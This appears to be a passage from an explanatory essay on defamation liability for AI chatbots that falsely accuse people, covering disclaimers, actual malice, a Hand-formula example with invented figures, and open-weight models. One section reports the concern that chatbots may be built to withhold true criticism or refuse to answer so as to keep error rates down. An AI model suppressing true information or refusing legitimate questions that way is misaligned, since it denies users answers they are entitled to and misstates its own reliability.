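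American law is more lenient toward some private warnings. Volokh, writing for Reason, gives the example of Alan, who tells his friend Betty about a rumour that her employee is a thief. Alan is immune from liability so that people can protect their friends. If the baker's sister had passed on a rumour about Tennick, she might have had the same protection. It is difficult to extend this protection to a company that answers millions of strangers, because it doesn't owe them the loyalty a friend would.

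The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers what may be the best argument for leniency, that an AI answer is a useful first attempt which the user can then investigate. The law already protects people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. The law professor John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's full article for Jotwell, says Volokh considered a similar protection for AI answers and rejected it. Officials know they must investigate a report of abuse before acting on it, but many chatbot users act on the answer without investigating.

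Goldberg thinks proof will be a bigger obstacle than publication. A job applicant who can show that an employer rejected them because of a chatbot's answer would have a strong claim. Someone who knows that a certain question produces a falsehood about them, but not who has asked it, would struggle to prove any loss. The records that Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep would help. But they would also reveal what users had asked, so a court might have the company count the matching answers before ordering it to disclose anyone's name.

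### Do warnings change what people believe?

Courts have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters. Volokh thinks it matters little. Users who accept a chatbot's terms can't give up Tennick's right to sue, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing "Warning: We may sometimes publish inaccurate information" on its front page. People who repeat an accusation can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. Labelling the output as fiction could work, but Volokh notes that this would make a chatbot hard to sell.

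The warnings are easy to miss or misunderstand. One of Henderson's co-authors used a paid ChatGPT account for months and never saw the fuller warning on its start page, only a line of small print under each chat. By May 2024, according to Wachter and colleagues, ChatGPT's warning no longer mentioned people. The warning on Google's Gemini did, and it told users to double-check answers. One way was to press a button that ran a Google search, but Google warned that the button could also be wrong, and might present a page as similar to Gemini's answer when the page contradicted it.

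Wachter and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people tended to find fast, confident speech more persuasive, and a study in which people rated assertive AI answers as more believable. These findings suggest that a chatbot's tone weakens the warning below its answers. The evidence is indirect because the experiments tested tone, not warnings, and the researchers call for more research. Lawyers did ignore the risk of error in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a judge penalised them for citing court decisions that ChatGPT made up.

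Researchers could test the warning's effect directly by showing employers an AI answer that falsely accuses an invented accountant, showing half of them the warning as well, and asking all of them whom they would interview. Asking only whether they believed the accusation would miss employers who merely had doubts about the accountant.

Warnings may also lose their effect as models improve. Henderson and colleagues expect errors to become more surprising once they are rare, even though the same warning stays on the screen. They also point out that if a warning does work, users who pass on an accusation have less excuse, because they knew it might be false.

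### When nobody has read the sentence

A public figure who sues an AI developer for defamation must prove that somebody at the company knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Henderson and colleagues distinguish knowing that a chatbot sometimes defames people from knowing that it has defamed Brian Lee. Courts have generally required knowledge of the particular falsehood, so a senator who has not complained to the company would probably lose. The user who repeated the claim may have believed it, in which case nobody would be liable.

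Notifying a developer that a statement is false can give it the knowledge it lacked. Volokh relies on *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court found that a newspaper had purposely avoided the truth. The subject of an article had made tapes available that supported his side, and nobody at the paper listened to them. A developer that ignored proof that a quotation was invented would be in much the same position. Volokh makes an exception when a chatbot accurately reports a credible source that the person disputes, because he is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate who is right. A newspaper might well have to, so his standard is lower than an editor's on this point.

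A rule based on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look for errors. Henderson and colleagues fear that developers will avoid finding out what their models generate, and that plaintiffs will use efforts to correct errors as evidence that the company knew about them. This is partly why they would drop the question of knowledge for AI output. But a senator could then win a lawsuit against a developer by proving that it had omitted a standard precaution, which would not be enough to win against a newspaper.

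Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the actual malice rule in *Sullivan*. If the rule exists to keep reporters from censoring themselves, it has little to do with software. The stronger reading seems to be that it exists so readers can hear criticism of officials. On that reading it also applies to chatbots, because a developer can suppress an awkward answer as easily as an editor can and may have less reason to resist doing so. Courts could keep the rule for public figures and still treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as they already do in some other areas of law.

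### What one precaution is worth

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A company should take a precaution if the burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a developer is considering one check. Before the chatbot shows an accusation against a named person, software would confirm that the cited pages support it and are about the same person. All the figures here are invented:

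- The check costs $0.10 per accusation.
- It stops a false accusation 4% of the time.
- One false accusation in 100 costs its subject $20,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the average loss is $200.

P × L is then 0.04 × $200 = $8, which is 80 times the cost of the check. But the check also makes mistakes. Suppose it blocks a true accusation 19% of the time. The burden then includes what readers lose by not seeing those accusations.

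| Average loss to readers from a blocked true accusation | Total burden per accusation | Harm prevented | Is the check due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.10 | $8.00 | Yes |
| $10 | $0.10 + 0.19 × $10 = $2.00 | $8.00 | Yes |
| $50 | $0.10 + 0.19 × $50 = $9.60 | $8.00 | No |

The answer changes at about $42. It depends mainly on how often the check suppresses true claims, and developers can reduce that loss by attributing a claim to its source instead of deleting it. The price of computing hardly matters, since the first two rows would still be "Yes" even at $1 per check.

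The formula assumes someone will make the company pay for the harm. If only one victim in 1,000 discovered the accusation and won compensation, the developer's expected bill would fall from $8 to $0.008, and the developer would save money by skipping a check that society needs. This is a strong reason to require records or have a regulator test the system, rather than rely on lawsuits alone.

The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Users and the company benefit from a quick answer, while Tennick loses her clients and gets nothing in return. It is also hard to put a price on humiliation, or on voters learning that a minister took bribes. An editor who declines to print an unsupported accusation against Tennick usually thinks she is entitled not to be called a criminal without evidence, even if checking would cost more than she stands to lose.

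### Would liability silence true criticism?

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh supports liability but takes its drawbacks seriously. Juries may misjudge technical evidence, and even a successful defence is expensive. Developers may be unable to buy insurance, which a company like OpenAI could survive but a small rival might not. Software also can't reliably tell public figures from private people, so a developer worried about negligence claims by private people may soften its answers about officials too. In favour of liability, Volokh quotes Justice White's observation that other businesses have to pay for the damage they cause.

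Henderson and colleagues worry that developers will build systems that write only pleasant things about people, or nothing at all, and so hide the truth about, for example, a sexual predator. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name suggests their concern is realistic. Defamation law does little to prevent this, because people can sue over a false accusation but not over a true one that a chatbot withheld. A safe harbour could correct the imbalance if it required developers to measure both false accusations and withheld true ones, and denied protection to a company that kept its error rate down by refusing to answer.

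Goldberg thinks too little liability is a more likely danger than too much. Victims will struggle to prove their losses, and he expects the technology industry to ask Congress for immunity after a few defeats, as it did in the 1990s.

So far, the proposals in Congress that bear most directly on this question would make it easier to sue AI developers. A 2023 Senate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have made clear that Section 230 immunity does not cover generative AI, but it never became law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* objects to that approach in a case about a teenager's suicide, arguing that a claim about what a chatbot's words did is a claim about speech, however lawyers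 label it. The objection is weaker in defamation, where *Gertz* already allows private people to sue over careless falsehoods.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather leave the matter to judges. He argues that early statutes fix rules before anyone understands the technology, and that large companies shape them to suit themselves. Ordinary defamation law has worked reasonably well so far, which supports his view. But judges can't decide every case, because people who never hear of an accusation against them don't sue.

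The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but Wachter and colleagues found that its draft compensated non-material harm only when it resulted from harm such as injury, property damage or lost data. Under that draft, damage to reputation alone would not qualify. The European Commission has since withdrawn a companion proposal on AI liability.

### Models that anyone can download

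These rules are easiest to apply when one company trains the model, runs it and answers complaints. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, different people do those tasks. If a small firm builds a background-check service on Meta's Llama and the service reports that Tennick went to prison, she could complain to Meta, but Meta can't change the copy on the firm's computers.

Henderson and colleagues think that a site that only hosts another company's model probably has Section 230 immunity, while the model's creator may not. The more someone modifies a model or steers it with elaborate prompts, the stronger the case for holding that person responsible instead of the original developer. Sometimes there will be nobody worth suing, because individuals are sharing the software among themselves.

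Contract terms do not cover every false statement a model makes about a person. Wachter and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 2 without a disclaimer for chatbot users, although its terms forbade developers to use the model to deceive people intentionally. A background-check firm whose software reports a conviction that never happened has not intended to deceive anyone. Wachter and colleagues would therefore apply their duty to commercial products built on a model as well as to the model's developer. They also recognise that a platform using another company's model may have limited power to retrain it.

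It makes sense to divide responsibility by what each company can control. The developer chooses the training and the tests before release, so it should answer for a model that invents crimes more often than a carefully designed one would. The firm that deploys the model decides how to use it and can add a search step, a filter and a complaints form. The court in Hamm reasoned similarly when it held a beauty-treatment company responsible for the chatbot on its website.

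A warning is also more useful to a business than to the baker. A firm that knows how often OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b hallucinates about people can test the model on its own cases, connect it to court records or choose a different model. If it instead sells reports on job applicants based only on the model's memory, it will have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care.
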